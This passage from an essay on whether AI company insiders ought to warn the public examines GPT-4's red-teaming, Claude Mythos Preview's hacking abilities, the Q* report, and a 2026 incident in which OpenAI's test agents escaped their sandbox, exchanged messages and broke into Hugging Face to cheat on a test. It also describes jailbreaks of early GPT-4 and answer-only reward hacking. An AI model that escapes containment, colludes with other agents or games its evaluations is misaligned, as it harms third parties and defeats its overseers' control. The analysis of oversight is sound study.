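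Safety work took up most of that time. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 as soon as training ended, the public would have learned about it much earlier but would have had a more dangerous version. A long delay before release is therefore not in itself a sign that a company is hiding something.

Before GPT-4's release, OpenAI's staff were already using it for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-4*. Outside the company, the testers, business customers with early access, and forecasters whom OpenAI had asked about the effects of a release also knew about the model. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

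After 14 March any subscriber could find out what GPT-4 could do, but not how it worked. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training method and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety.

### What Nathan Labenz saw and whom he told

Nathan Labenz, one of the early testers, later described how he tried to raise an alarm. He worked at Waymark, a company that makes video advertisements with AI, and got access in August 2022 because Waymark was an OpenAI customer. He published his account, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. In it, he recalls asking whether he could join a safety review, and then testing the model for two months, unpaid, for about 80 hours a week.

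He concluded that GPT-4 matched experts on many routine tasks but did not make discoveries. The first version he used attempted any request. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Late in the project, OpenAI gave the testers a version that was supposed to refuse unsafe requests, but it still answered when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

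Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the release because he expected GPT-4 to do far more good than harm. He also said that the company did not have the model under control, and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release unless safety methods improved. He asked what conditions GPT-4 had to meet before release, but staff would not tell him. As one of the most active testers, he felt it was his "duty" to inform more senior people. Under Davis's theory, an invited tester has no such duty, but Labenz seems to have thought that his knowledge was enough to create one.

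Labenz consulted a few friends in AI safety research. They had heard rumours about GPT-4 but no credible account of what it could do, and they advised him to approach the board. The board member he spoke to had seen a demonstration but had never used the model, more than two months after Labenz started testing it. Another tester he had consulted then told OpenAI about the conversation, and the company removed Labenz from the project for talking to outsiders. OpenAI staff told the board member not to trust him, and she wrote to him that she would take the matter up internally.

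Labenz thought about going to a newspaper or a member of Congress but decided to wait. Weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. Users got around its safety controls on the first day, but the controls worked far better than those he had tested, and he gave the company the benefit of the doubt. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he kept the story to himself for a year because telling it would have felt like an attack on OpenAI. In his essay he also admits he worried about damaging his relationship with the company.

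OpenAI's documents support part of Labenz's account. The system card describes the testing programme and includes a question much like his, about killing the most people with one dollar, to show how the early model behaved. OpenAI reports more testers than the 30 or so Labenz remembers, of whom half were active, but it may have counted people who joined later or worked separately.

He is the only source for the conversation with the board member, her reply and the reason for his removal. Two later accounts of other events make it more believable that the board was poorly informed. Helen Toner, a former director, said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, who reports that in winter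 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

### Mythos Preview, from internal use to public release

During training, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview would be very capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before allowing widespread internal use, to make sure that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). They found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

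Anthropic's latest public risk report, which apparently came out on the same day, did not discuss any model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. The company's policy required the report to cover an internally used model only if Anthropic judged that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who outside Anthropic knew |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff began using an early version | Nobody whom Anthropic has named |
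| March | METR tested an early version, and Anthropic warned US officials about the model | METR's evaluators and some officials |
| 26 March | The magazine *Fortune* reported on draft blog posts that Anthropic had left in a public database | The public knew that the model existed and that Anthropic thought it a serious cybersecurity risk |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced the model and gave access to more than 40 organisations | The public had Anthropic's detailed account, and the partners could test it |
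| April | The UK AI Security Institute published its test | The public had an independent result on hacking ability |
| 8 May | METR published its estimate | The public had an independent result on long tasks |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards | Customers could try a comparable model themselves |

The table probably leaves out some people. Anthropic also gave the model to other outside testers, including government organisations, but did not say when each started. Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private chat group got access without permission on 7 April.

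The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how well the model could attack a simulated computer network. Mythos Preview did best, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, measured something broader, which it calls the time horizon. It gives a model tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to that time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 per cent chance of success.

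METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. So even evaluators with access could not say how capable the model was, only that it had reached the limit of their test. METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR can defend the figure. Its staff had therefore seen the model at work at least five weeks before METR published the result.

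Thirty days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, outsiders could learn that it existed. They could read a detailed account of it after 42 days, and customers could try a comparable model after 105. The 105-day figure is the closest equivalent to GPT-4's seven months, but I count GPT-4's lead time from the end of training and Mythos Preview's from the start of wide internal use. Some employees already knew by then that Mythos Preview was unusually capable, so its figures are minimums.

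### How soon rivals catch up

Rivals also affect how long insiders' knowledge stays exclusive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He was explaining why delaying the start of a new model's training by at least six weeks was a real sacrifice, so he had some reason to stress how close his competitors were. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months.

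These gaps are about as long as the lead times. An employee's silence deprives the public of very little if a rival soon reveals the same thing, but the rival can keep its model private too. If two companies each have an equally capable unreleased model, there are more insiders than before, but the public still knows nothing.

Epoch's four-month estimate mostly leaves out the insiders' lead time, because researchers can usually measure only models that companies have released or let them test. It instead measures how long the public must wait for a version that anyone can examine.

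No competitor revealed what GPT-4's testers knew, and when OpenAI released the model, it still scored considerably better on benchmarks than existing language models. Some of the knowledge about Mythos Preview was easier to obtain. In one independent test, all eight open models, including a small one that was very cheap to run, identified a software flaw that Anthropic had publicised as Mythos Preview's discovery. People without access to Anthropic's model could therefore have found the flaw, though they would still have needed to know where to look.

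Some insiders have said there was little to reveal. In 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the company's internal models were not far ahead of those the public could use. She was in a position to know, but her statement applied only to that time. In the autumn of 2022 the public had nothing like GPT-4, and in November 2026 employees of AI companies again claimed that internal models were far stronger than public ones.

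### Mathematics from models nobody else can use

By late 2026, outsiders had another way to judge a model they could not use. If the company published a proof the model had produced, mathematicians could check it. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A plagiarism controversy partly overshadowed that claim, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude*.

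On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Readers can therefore learn more about the model from the smaller number of results that someone has checked and found to be new than from the total.

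The most famous claim came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and a huge amount of Lean code, but no conventional paper. He said he had tried to write out the argument and reached more than 250,000 pages.

On the day of the announcement, no outside mathematician had vouched for the proof, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then told Bloomberg he had verified the work on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications by professional mathematicians.

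These checks make an ordinary logical slip unlikely. Experts must still confirm that the code correctly states the Riemann hypothesis and relies on no hidden assumptions, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for solving the problem, still listed it as unsolved on 20 November. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

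Even if the proof is correct, it may not be evidence about an unreleased model. Alpöge did not say which version of Claude he used. The timeline in his note runs from 6 October to 16 November, and Anthropic released a new version of its Mythos model on 9 November. He might have used that version, a private one or several. Anthropic's result from August is less spectacular but is better evidence about unreleased models, because the company said that the model that produced it was unreleased.

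Alpöge's result was announced four days after the last entry in his timeline. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public for the first time, and he called the timing "horrible". He had asked Amodei whether he could announce the proof, and wrote that there had been "a constraint to respect" but that he could not bear to wait any longer. An employee with good news and a sympathetic chief executive could publish within a week, whereas Labenz lost his access after taking bad news to a director.

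Insiders can also be wrong about what their models have done. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and colleagues repeated the claim. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. Bloom could correct the mistake at once because the claim was public and specific. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked a statement that an internal model was astonishingly good at mathematics.

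A published proof is good evidence of a model's mathematical ability. But companies choose which successes to publish, and a proof doesn't show whether the model refuses dangerous requests or obeys its instructions. Proofs also don't usually reveal a danger. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, has no immediate practical applications, unlike the work on encryption that Anthropic was reportedly about to announce at the end of November.

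### What an earlier warning could have changed

If Labenz had gone to a newspaper after OpenAI removed him, readers would have learned about GPT-4 perhaps four months early. He could not honestly have told them to avoid it, because he thought it was safe enough to release. He was more afraid of a successor that did not yet exist. But legislators might have started work sooner on rules for testing such models.

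Publicity could also have done harm. OpenAI had asked its forecasters what would reduce "acceleration", meaning faster AI development and a race in which companies lower their safety standards. They predicted that a further six-month delay and quieter publicity would both help. If they were right, a front-page story about a secret model of nearly human ability might have encouraged the race that worried Labenz. But their forecast was about OpenAI's own publicity, and a story about poor safety controls could have had a different effect.

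The board was a better audience because it could demand tests, delay the release or replace the chief executive. Labenz approached the project team first and then a director, which is roughly what De George's conditions require. By his account, the director then accepted the word of the people whose work Labenz was questioning. That gave Labenz a reason to go further, but the better controls on ChatGPT soon weakened that reason. I think his silence after that was defensible, though wanting to stay on good terms with OpenAI is a poor reason for it.

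He did know of one specific fault that he believed OpenAI could have fixed at modest cost. He had written a prompt that made GPT-4 carry out spear phishing, in which a fraudster deceives a chosen victim with personalised messages. The prompt worked on every version of the model until November 2023, and even then a subtler one still worked. He recognised that publishing the prompt would have helped criminals, but he could have said that the fault existed without explaining how to exploit it.

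A few weeks' warning mattered more for Mythos Preview, because the model could find software flaws that developers could then repair. Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had found and fixed 271 flaws with the model's help. It might have started several weeks sooner if it had gotten access when Anthropic's staff did. But an employee could not have made that happen just by telling Mozilla that Anthropic had a model that was good at hacking. Mozilla needed the model itself or a list of the flaws, and Anthropic controlled both.

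The leak on 26 March gives some idea of what a general warning achieves. The public learned that the model existed and that Anthropic considered it a serious cybersecurity risk, but did not learn of any particular flaw. The best-known public response came after the details were released, when the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank executives together on 7 April, within hours of the full announcement. The leak is weak evidence, though, because officials had received private warnings in March and may already have been preparing.

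Too few people are available to act on even detailed warnings. By September developers had fixed less than 1 per cent of the flaws that Mythos had found, according to Patrick Garrity, a security researcher. Humans do most of the work of confirming and repairing flaws, so six more weeks would have helped only developers with staff to spare.

An employee whose warning relied on the most alarming test score could also have misled people. In Anthropic's test on Firefox code, Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing in 72.4 per cent of attempts. Without the two easiest flaws, which Mozilla had already patched, the figure was below 5 per cent. The test environment also lacked some of the browser's normal protections. The model was still dangerous, as Mozilla's repairs suggest, but the 72.4 per cent figure alone would have exaggerated what an attacker could do to an up-to-date browser.

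Some of the danger from Mythos Preview arose during the lead time, because Anthropic's staff were already using the model. The company later disclosed that early internal versions had occasionally taken reckless actions, and that it had found problems in its own safety processes after internal use began. A competitor with an equally capable model could have shown the public what such a model can do, but not what had happened inside Anthropic. If the company had left this out of its system card, the public could probably have learned of it only from an insider.

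## The Q* report of 2023: private result, published methods

The people who tested GPT-4 and Mythos Preview worked with finished models, but employees can also learn of an advance much earlier, when it is only a promising experiment. In November 2023 Reuters reported that an experimental project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") had alarmed some of OpenAI's researchers. The method behind it was probably already in print, partly in papers by OpenAI staff.

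### What Reuters reported and who disputed it

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November and agreed to take him back on 21 November. A day later Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023), in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, reported that several staff researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Two anonymous sources told Reuters about the letter and described it as one item on a longer list of the board's grievances.

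One source said that the new model could solve certain mathematical problems if it had vast computing resources, according to RNZ's *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023). It did maths only at grade-school level, but its success made the researchers very optimistic about what would follow. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not check what Q* could do. The staff who had reportedly written the letter did not reply to questions, and the sources did not specify which dangers it described.

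The Verge, a technology news site, soon contradicted that report, citing a source who said that the board had never received such a letter and that OpenAI's research progress had played no part in the dismissal. Pixel Envy's blog post *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* pointed out that The Verge had one source against the earlier report's two, and that readers could accept either report without believing that OpenAI had made a breakthrough. According to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), two people familiar with the board's thinking then told The Messenger, another news site, that the board had received no letter and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one.

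The denials deserve some weight because people close to the board had little reason to deny receiving a letter that would have helped the directors. More than 700 employees had threatened to quit over the dismissal, and a warning from scientists about human survival would have been a much better explanation than the one the board had given.

OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters. One of the Reuters sources said Mira Murati had acknowledged both the project and a letter in a message to staff. An OpenAI spokesperson said the message had only alerted staff to media stories, without commenting on their accuracy. When The Verge asked Altman about Q*, he called the story an "unfortunate leak" and would not discuss it. The Decoder took this as indirect confirmation that the project existed. That seems fair, but his remark gives no information about the letter. Futurism reported that Altman again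 declined to discuss Q* with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

Later evidence makes it unlikely that Q* caused Altman's dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed him, wrote on X after leaving the board in November 2023 that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", according to Fortune (2023). The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed the former directors. It concluded, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, that the board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner testified in a 2026 trial that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reported.

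None of this settles whether researchers wrote a letter, because the board could have received a warning and dismissed its chief executive for other reasons. It is also unconfirmed whether the board received a letter, what the letter warned of, and how capable Q* was at the time.

### How a model can learn from its own correct answers

OpenAI and other companies later released what they call reasoning models, which work through problems in a long written chain of thought before answering. The models learn to do this well largely by practising on problems with checkable answers.

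In one problem from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. She has 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, which is 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at this:

1. It follows the steps above and answers 6.
2. It takes a dozen to be ten, gets 80 cookies and answers 5.
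3. It divides 8 by 16, forgetting that the 8 stands for dozens, and answers one half.
4. It adds the four and the two and answers 6.

A simple program compares each answer with the known one and accepts the first and fourth attempts. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make it more likely to write steps like those in the accepted attempts. The developers repeat this with thousands of problems, using the improved model to write the next round of attempts.

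The fourth attempt passes a check of the answer alone, even though its reasoning is nonsense. This weakness matters less over many problems, because sound arithmetic gives the right result far more often than adding two numbers from the question. Developers can also use a checker that evaluates each step, which would reject the fourth attempt.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, write the aim of such training as a formula:

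J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is the known answer to problem i and ŷᵢ is the model's answer. 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. E is the average over the model's possible attempts, so J is the expected number of problems it gets right. If the model solves the cookie problem half the time, that problem adds 0.5 to J. The goal of training is to raise J, and in this simple version wrong attempts count for zero, so the model learns only from its successes.

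### What anyone could read before November 2023

OpenAI had published an important part of this two years before the Reuters story. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and trained one model to write solutions and another, the verifier, to estimate how likely each solution was to be correct. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose one. This improved the results about as much as making the model 30 times larger, but the first model did not learn from the verifier's choices.

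Zelikman and colleagues, at Stanford and Google, added that step in March 2022. They had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained the model on those and repeated the process. A model learns nothing this way from problems it never solves, so for those they gave it the answer as a hint and had it work backwards. They used GPT-J, a fairly small model that anyone could download. It scored 5.8 per cent on GSM8K when trained to give answers directly and 10.7 per cent with their method. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field from December 2022, described how each improved model could produce better training data for the next.

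In May 2023 another OpenAI team, Lightman and colleagues, published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which compared checkers that judged a whole solution with checkers trained on feedback about every step. Feedback on each step worked better at every amount of data they tried, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Using this feedback, their system scored 78.2 per cent on problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, according to *TextualVerifier* (2025).

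That figure makes the Reuters account puzzling, because competition questions are much harder than grade-school ones. Six months earlier, OpenAI had already published a more impressive score than anything the source described. Small models built outside OpenAI could also do grade-school maths. *TinyGSM* (December 2023) reported 81.5 per cent on GSM8K from a model even smaller than GPT-J, with a verifier to choose among its answers.

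The ability to solve such problems therefore cannot have been the secret. If the source was accurate, something else about Q* must have impressed the researchers. Perhaps it had learned with little human help, or its scores were rising quickly as they gave it more computing power.

### Knowing the method and knowing that it works

OpenAI's researchers may have known something outsiders didn't, even though the method was published, because they had seen what happened when a company with huge computing resources applied it. Similarly, an oil company's rivals all know how to drill, but only the company that has drilled a test well knows whether it struck oil.

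Nobody could have worked out the result from the papers alone. GPT-J still failed almost nine out of ten grade-school math problems after Zelikman and colleagues trained it, and the older GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on simple arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues found that performance improved with more attempts per problem up to about 400, then fell, apparently because the search turned up wrong solutions that the verifier wrongly rated highly. An outside expert who had read all the papers could reasonably have expected the method either to transform the field or to stall.

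The public saw that the approach worked when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, nearly ten months after the Reuters story. OpenAI showed what the model could do but did not publish its training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, on 20 January 2025 with a paper explaining its method. This was about four months after o1-preview and 14 months after the Reuters story.

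DeepSeek's researchers had mostly rewarded correct final answers. In an early version of the model, this raised the score on a difficult American high-school competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. They also tried checking each step, the approach that did best in the 2023 OpenAI paper, but found that the benefits did not justify the extra effort in large-scale training. So even a reader who correctly guessed that one of the published methods would succeed might have chosen the wrong one.

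The 295 days measure how long insiders had the result to themselves only if o1 developed from Q*. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was developing a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly known as Q*, and when o1 came out, the press identified it as Strawberry. The connection is therefore likely, but the evidence for it comes mainly from unnamed sources. Even a real connection wouldn't show that the 2023 experiment used the same training method as o1. If the connection is real, insiders probably knew the result for somewhat longer than 295 days, because they must have seen it before anyone leaked it. That would be longer than the seven months GPT-4 stayed private after its training.

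### Whether the result created a duty to warn

A researcher who watched Q* solve its problems in early November 2023 and was frightened would have had no duty to explain the method, since it was already public. Only the result was private, and its meaning was very uncertain.

To conclude from the result that there was a grave danger, she had to predict that the scores would keep rising until the model could do difficult scientific work, and that such a model would endanger people. Not all her colleagues agreed. Two people familiar with the project told The Atlantic that OpenAI had applied the algorithm to maths problems, but they doubted that it was enough of a breakthrough to justify existential dread. They presumably had access to much the same evidence as those who were alarmed.

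If Q* did lead to o1, the optimists were right about the first prediction. The finished o1 correctly answered about 70 per cent of the questions in a test written for people with doctorates in science, roughly as well as the experts did. But the optimists' evidence in November 2023 was apparently thin, consisting of some grade-school arithmetic and a promising trend. The second prediction does not follow from the first, because a model's skill at physics problems is weak evidence of whether it will obey instructions or who will misuse it.

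She could avoid much of this difficulty by reporting only what she had seen. She had good evidence for saying, "Our scores are rising faster than I expected, and I don't know what that means." Kumar and Santoro's rule against disclosing claims without adequate evidence would permit that statement, but would probably rule out telling the public that humanity was in danger.

The board was the obvious place to take such a statement. It could have asked for the full results, invited an outside evaluator or set conditions for further training, and a false alarm would have taken up only a few meetings. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a director and very likely knew about the research. The outside directors may not have known, and Labenz's experience with GPT-4 suggests they could not count on hearing from staff. If she believed the danger was grave and these directors were uninformed,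 then under the argument from knowledge she had a duty to tell them. The letter Reuters described, if it existed, would have fulfilled that duty.

A duty to tell the public is much harder to defend. Readers of the Reuters story learned that an AI discovery might threaten humanity, but they could do nothing about it. Officials might have used the time to plan for models that could do advanced science, but they would have needed to see the results to know whether the claim deserved attention. AI companies get many promising early results that lead nowhere, so Richardson's objection to frequent, vague warnings applies here too.

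In this case, a public warning might also have hastened the development the employee feared. The methods were largely public, and the valuable secret was that they worked. Anyone who revealed that would have shown rival companies where to invest.

This drawback is easy to exaggerate. A rival who hears a rumour of success does not learn which version of the method succeeded, on what problems or with how much computing power. Academics kept publishing variations on the work of Zelikman and colleagues in 2024 and 2025, but they might well have done so without the leak. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists several of these variations. DeepSeek released its model only after everyone could test the result for themselves with o1-preview.

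The evidence also grew stronger while the results remained secret. Reuters reported that by the middle of 2024, OpenAI staff had demonstrated a system that could answer science and maths questions that no model on sale could answer. An employee who saw those demonstrations no longer had to guess from results on grade-school arithmetic whether the method would work. She still could not show that the system was dangerous, but she had a much stronger reason than her colleagues had in 2023 to ask the board or a government evaluator to examine it before its release.

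## The Hugging Face breach: warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

The signatories of the 2024 open letter claimed that AI companies know more than the public about what their models can do and how well their protective measures work. OpenAI's staff had such knowledge in 2026. In July, AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Months earlier, two employees had reportedly told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

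### How the breach became public

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (models that can act on a computer, for instance by running programs) could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the agents' full ability. The agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, mainly to try to cheat on the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote in a letter to the company that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and some 700 took part in the attack.

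The agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for several of Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they reached was a set of solutions to the test, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring*.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate the agents, but they did not find evidence that the agents were probably responsible for the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement. The company told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

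On 26 August OpenAI published a longer account, which described three earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, staff took the affected service offline and repaired it. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

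Casar complained that OpenAI had let its tests continue after each of these signs. This is a little unfair to the people who responded on 5 July, since they shut down the compromised service and tried to close the gap. But the leaders of the response did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages, which the other team had noticed in May. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

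METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, released a separate investigation on the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. It covers the period from 26 June to 13 July, so it does not include the events of May.

### What the two employees told executives

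On 29 September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had also received a more general warning (DT Next reprinted the article as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives that they were worried about how the company monitored and secured its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. According to the employees, the company then added no security measures. Staff also told the newspaper that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that each time the company dismissed them or acted too slowly.

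The reporters had seen the emails, but the claim that nothing changed depends on the employees' word. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and recognised "a need to move faster". In the article, he does not dispute the emails or the executives' answer. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives readers some reason for caution.

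But OpenAI's own statements support the employees' main complaint. In its August technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of models' chains of thought had concentrated on staff using models for coding, rather than on research work such as training and tests. On 29 October the company said that it had not run its monitors for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that developers did not intend, during the test that led to the breach. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reproduces that statement. The two employees were right that OpenAI had a gap in its monitoring, although the statement doesn't prove that they had this test in mind.

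Twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, repeated the story in a 29 October letter to Sam Altman that also objected to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. The letter cites the Times, so it is not a second source for the warning. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the Democrats also wrote that OpenAI had not mentioned the warning in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

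That omission is weak evidence of concealment, because Casar wrote the earlier letter on 10 August, before the Times reported the emails. But he had asked about reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. On 2 September he complained that OpenAI had not confirmed or denied those reports in any document. With an answer, Congress would at least have known whether monitoring was a known problem.

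Nobody has published the date of the employees' emails. If "months before" means at least two months before the attack, the employees sent them by about 11 May, and the public learned of the warning more than four and a half months later. That is longer than the 105 days customers waited for a model comparable to Mythos Preview. The warning might have stayed private indefinitely if the breach had not drawn reporters' attention to it.

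### De George's conditions and the two employees

Richard De George argues that an employee may go to the public if her company threatens serious harm, she has told her superior, and she has exhausted the other internal channels. She must do so if she also has convincing documented evidence and a good chance of success.

The danger was probably serious enough, because a model that is good at hacking can hurt people outside the company if nobody is watching it. But the public record does not show what the two employees expected to happen or which tests they meant. Their emails also concerned the security of the models, so they may have been thinking mainly of theft. The limited damage at Hugging Face does not settle whether the danger was serious enough, because that depends on the harm the employees could reasonably have foreseen when they wrote.

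The two employees clearly reported the problem inside the company, and to people well above an ordinary manager. Nobody has reported whether they also tried the internal channels for safety reports that Pusateri mentioned, or the board's Safety and Security Committee, which could have asked the executives to explain themselves. If colleagues had been complaining for months without success, another email to the same executives would have been pointless, but directors can overrule executives.

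The evidence is harder to judge, because the emails prove only that the employees gave a warning, not that it was correct. To show that it was correct, the employees would have needed something like a list of tests that OpenAI ran without monitors, and the public record does not show whether they had one. The internal team's observations from late May would have been much stronger evidence, because they showed agents escaping. The two employees may have written before then, and there is no sign that they ever saw them.

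Even with a complete list of unmonitored tests, an impartial observer might have disagreed with the employees about how much the lack of monitoring mattered. OpenAI was relying on isolated test environments to keep its agents away from the internet, and many engineers might have thought that was enough. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI concluded from the breach that it should not rely on such isolation alone. Before July, the employees would have had to show this without a breach as evidence.

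They also might not have succeeded. The executives had already refused to slow down, and a newspaper story about inadequate monitoring might have changed nothing as long as the company could say that no accident had happened. Security researchers outside OpenAI had trouble too. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research non-profit, said his team's report of a serious flaw made no progress until he contacted people he knew at the company.

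The response to the Times article is weak evidence of whether an earlier article would have worked. Members of Congress took up the warning within a month, but by then OpenAI had already expanded its monitoring and paused training of its most advanced models in response to the breach in July and another escape in September. The employees could not have pointed to these incidents in the spring.

Under De George's conditions, the two employees were probably permitted to warn the public before July, provided that they had tried the board or reasonably thought that would be useless. The public record does not show that they were obligated to do so.

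### Whether the last two conditions excuse almost everyone

This result is uncomfortable because the employees had identified a real weakness, and another company suffered when OpenAI's agents got out. De George's last two conditions would also excuse most other insiders. An employee can rarely document a danger without copying files that her contract forbids her to take. Her employer also decides which records exist, and if nobody monitors a test, there are no logs to show an impartial observer.

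She is even less able to predict what a warning will achieve, since that depends on how editors, officials and executives react. The success condition also favours the worst employers. If a company is known for ignoring criticism, its staff have little reason to think speaking out will help, so under this condition they have no duty to do it, even though the public most needs to hear from staff at such companies.

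De George has reasons to be strict. We can blame people for failing to meet an obligation, and it seems harsh to blame someone for staying silent to keep her job when speaking out would probably have accomplished nothing. A duty to publicise every undocumented worry would also produce the flood of vague warnings that Richardson feared in *Thompson*.

These reasons justify high standards for telling the public, but not the same standards for every audience. By Tobriner's reasoning about evidence in *Tarasoff*, an employee who approaches a director or regulator needs only enough evidence to make the records worth checking.

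The required chance of success should likewise depend on how much the employee risks by giving the warning. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the board will order proper monitoring if she writes to it. De George would excuse her from writing, because she does not have good reason to expect success. But writing to the board usually risks less than leaking documents, and a one-in-five chance of preventing attacks on other companies is worth that risk, though it might not be worth losing her career.

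By this standard, the two employees probably had a duty to go to the board once the executives refused, unless they had already done so or expected severe retaliation. A duty to tell the public would require more evidence than anyone has shown they had.

They spoke to a newspaper only after the breach. Like Boisjoly's testimony about Challenger, their account came too late to prevent the harm that made people pay attention to it. But Congress learned from it that executives had heard about the monitoring problem beforehand, which neither OpenAI's reports nor the investigation by METR and Redwood had revealed.

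### Could better monitoring have stopped the attack?

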